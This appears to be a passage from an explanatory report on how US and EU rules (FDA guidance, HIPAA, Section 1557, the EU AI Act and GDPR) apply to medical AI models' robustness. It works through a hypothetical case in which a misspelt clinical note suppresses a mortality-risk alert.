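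### Safety rules for devices and AI systems

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. Congress excluded software for administrative work such as billing, and some decision support for clinicians, provided they can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A model that turns a long discharge summary into a single risk score may not qualify for the decision support exclusion, because a nurse cannot see which words produced the score.

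Makers of devices that can connect to the internet must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses. The agency's cybersecurity guidance, which it revised in June 2025, recommends analysing possible threats and testing the device against them. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning and model evasion among the threats to consider, and recommends reporting performance for different groups of patients. FDA guidance is not binding, so a maker can show that its device is safe in another way.

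Abtahi and colleagues conclude that regulators rarely require tests against adversarial attacks. They add that HIPAA and the GDPR can make poisoning harder to detect, because they restrict how investigators can compare records across patients and hospitals. The restrictions are probably a greater obstacle to comparisons between hospitals than within one, since HIPAA allows a hospital to use its own records to check the quality of its care.

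The EU's AI Act is more explicit. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data and adversarial examples, which the article describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, which would include ordinary typing mistakes. It sets no maximum attack success rate.

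The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by name, including emergency triage and health insurance pricing. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, including many medical devices. EU medical device law already requires software to perform reliably and to have basic protection against unauthorised access.

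### One hospital and one altered note

Suppose a US hospital buys a model that predicts patients' risk of dying, and the hospital sends an alert when that risk reaches 20%. The model gives a 58-year-old woman with pneumonia a risk of 30%, which is high enough for an alert. But if a nurse misspells "pneumonia", the predicted risk falls to 12% and no alert appears.

| Rule | What it requires in this case |
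|---|---|
| HIPAA's de-identification rules | Nothing, because the hospital is using an identified note to treat the patient |
| HIPAA's security rule | The hospital must guard electronic records against improper alteration, but this was an honest mistake |
| Section 1557 | Nothing on the evidence of one typing error |
| FDA rules | If the model is a medical device, its maker must meet the FDA's safety and security requirements, but no rule specifies a test with misspelt notes |
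| EU AI Act | Nothing for a system used only in the US |

A different edit would create different duties. If an intruder had changed the word, the hospital would have to investigate a security incident. If replacing "woman" with "man" lowered the predicted risk to 12% for no medical reason, the hospital would have grounds to suspect sex discrimination under Section 1557. If misspellings suppressed more alerts for Black patients than for White patients, a discrimination case would be harder to make since the July 2026 change, because nobody intended the difference.

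If the system counts as high-risk in the EU, Article 15 of the AI Act would eventually require the developer to address both accidental and deliberate typos. The hospital's duties would include monitoring the system and assigning trained staff to oversee it. The GDPR restricts decisions made by software alone if they seriously affect a person, so the hospital would be in a weaker legal position if nobody checked patients who received no alert.

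If the misspelling had instead caused a billing classifier to drop the pneumonia code, neither Section 1557 nor the FDA's device rules would normally apply. A person who deliberately altered the note to overcharge Medicare could face prosecution or a civil suit for fraud, but fraud laws do not require the hospital or the software's developer to make the classifier harder to fool.
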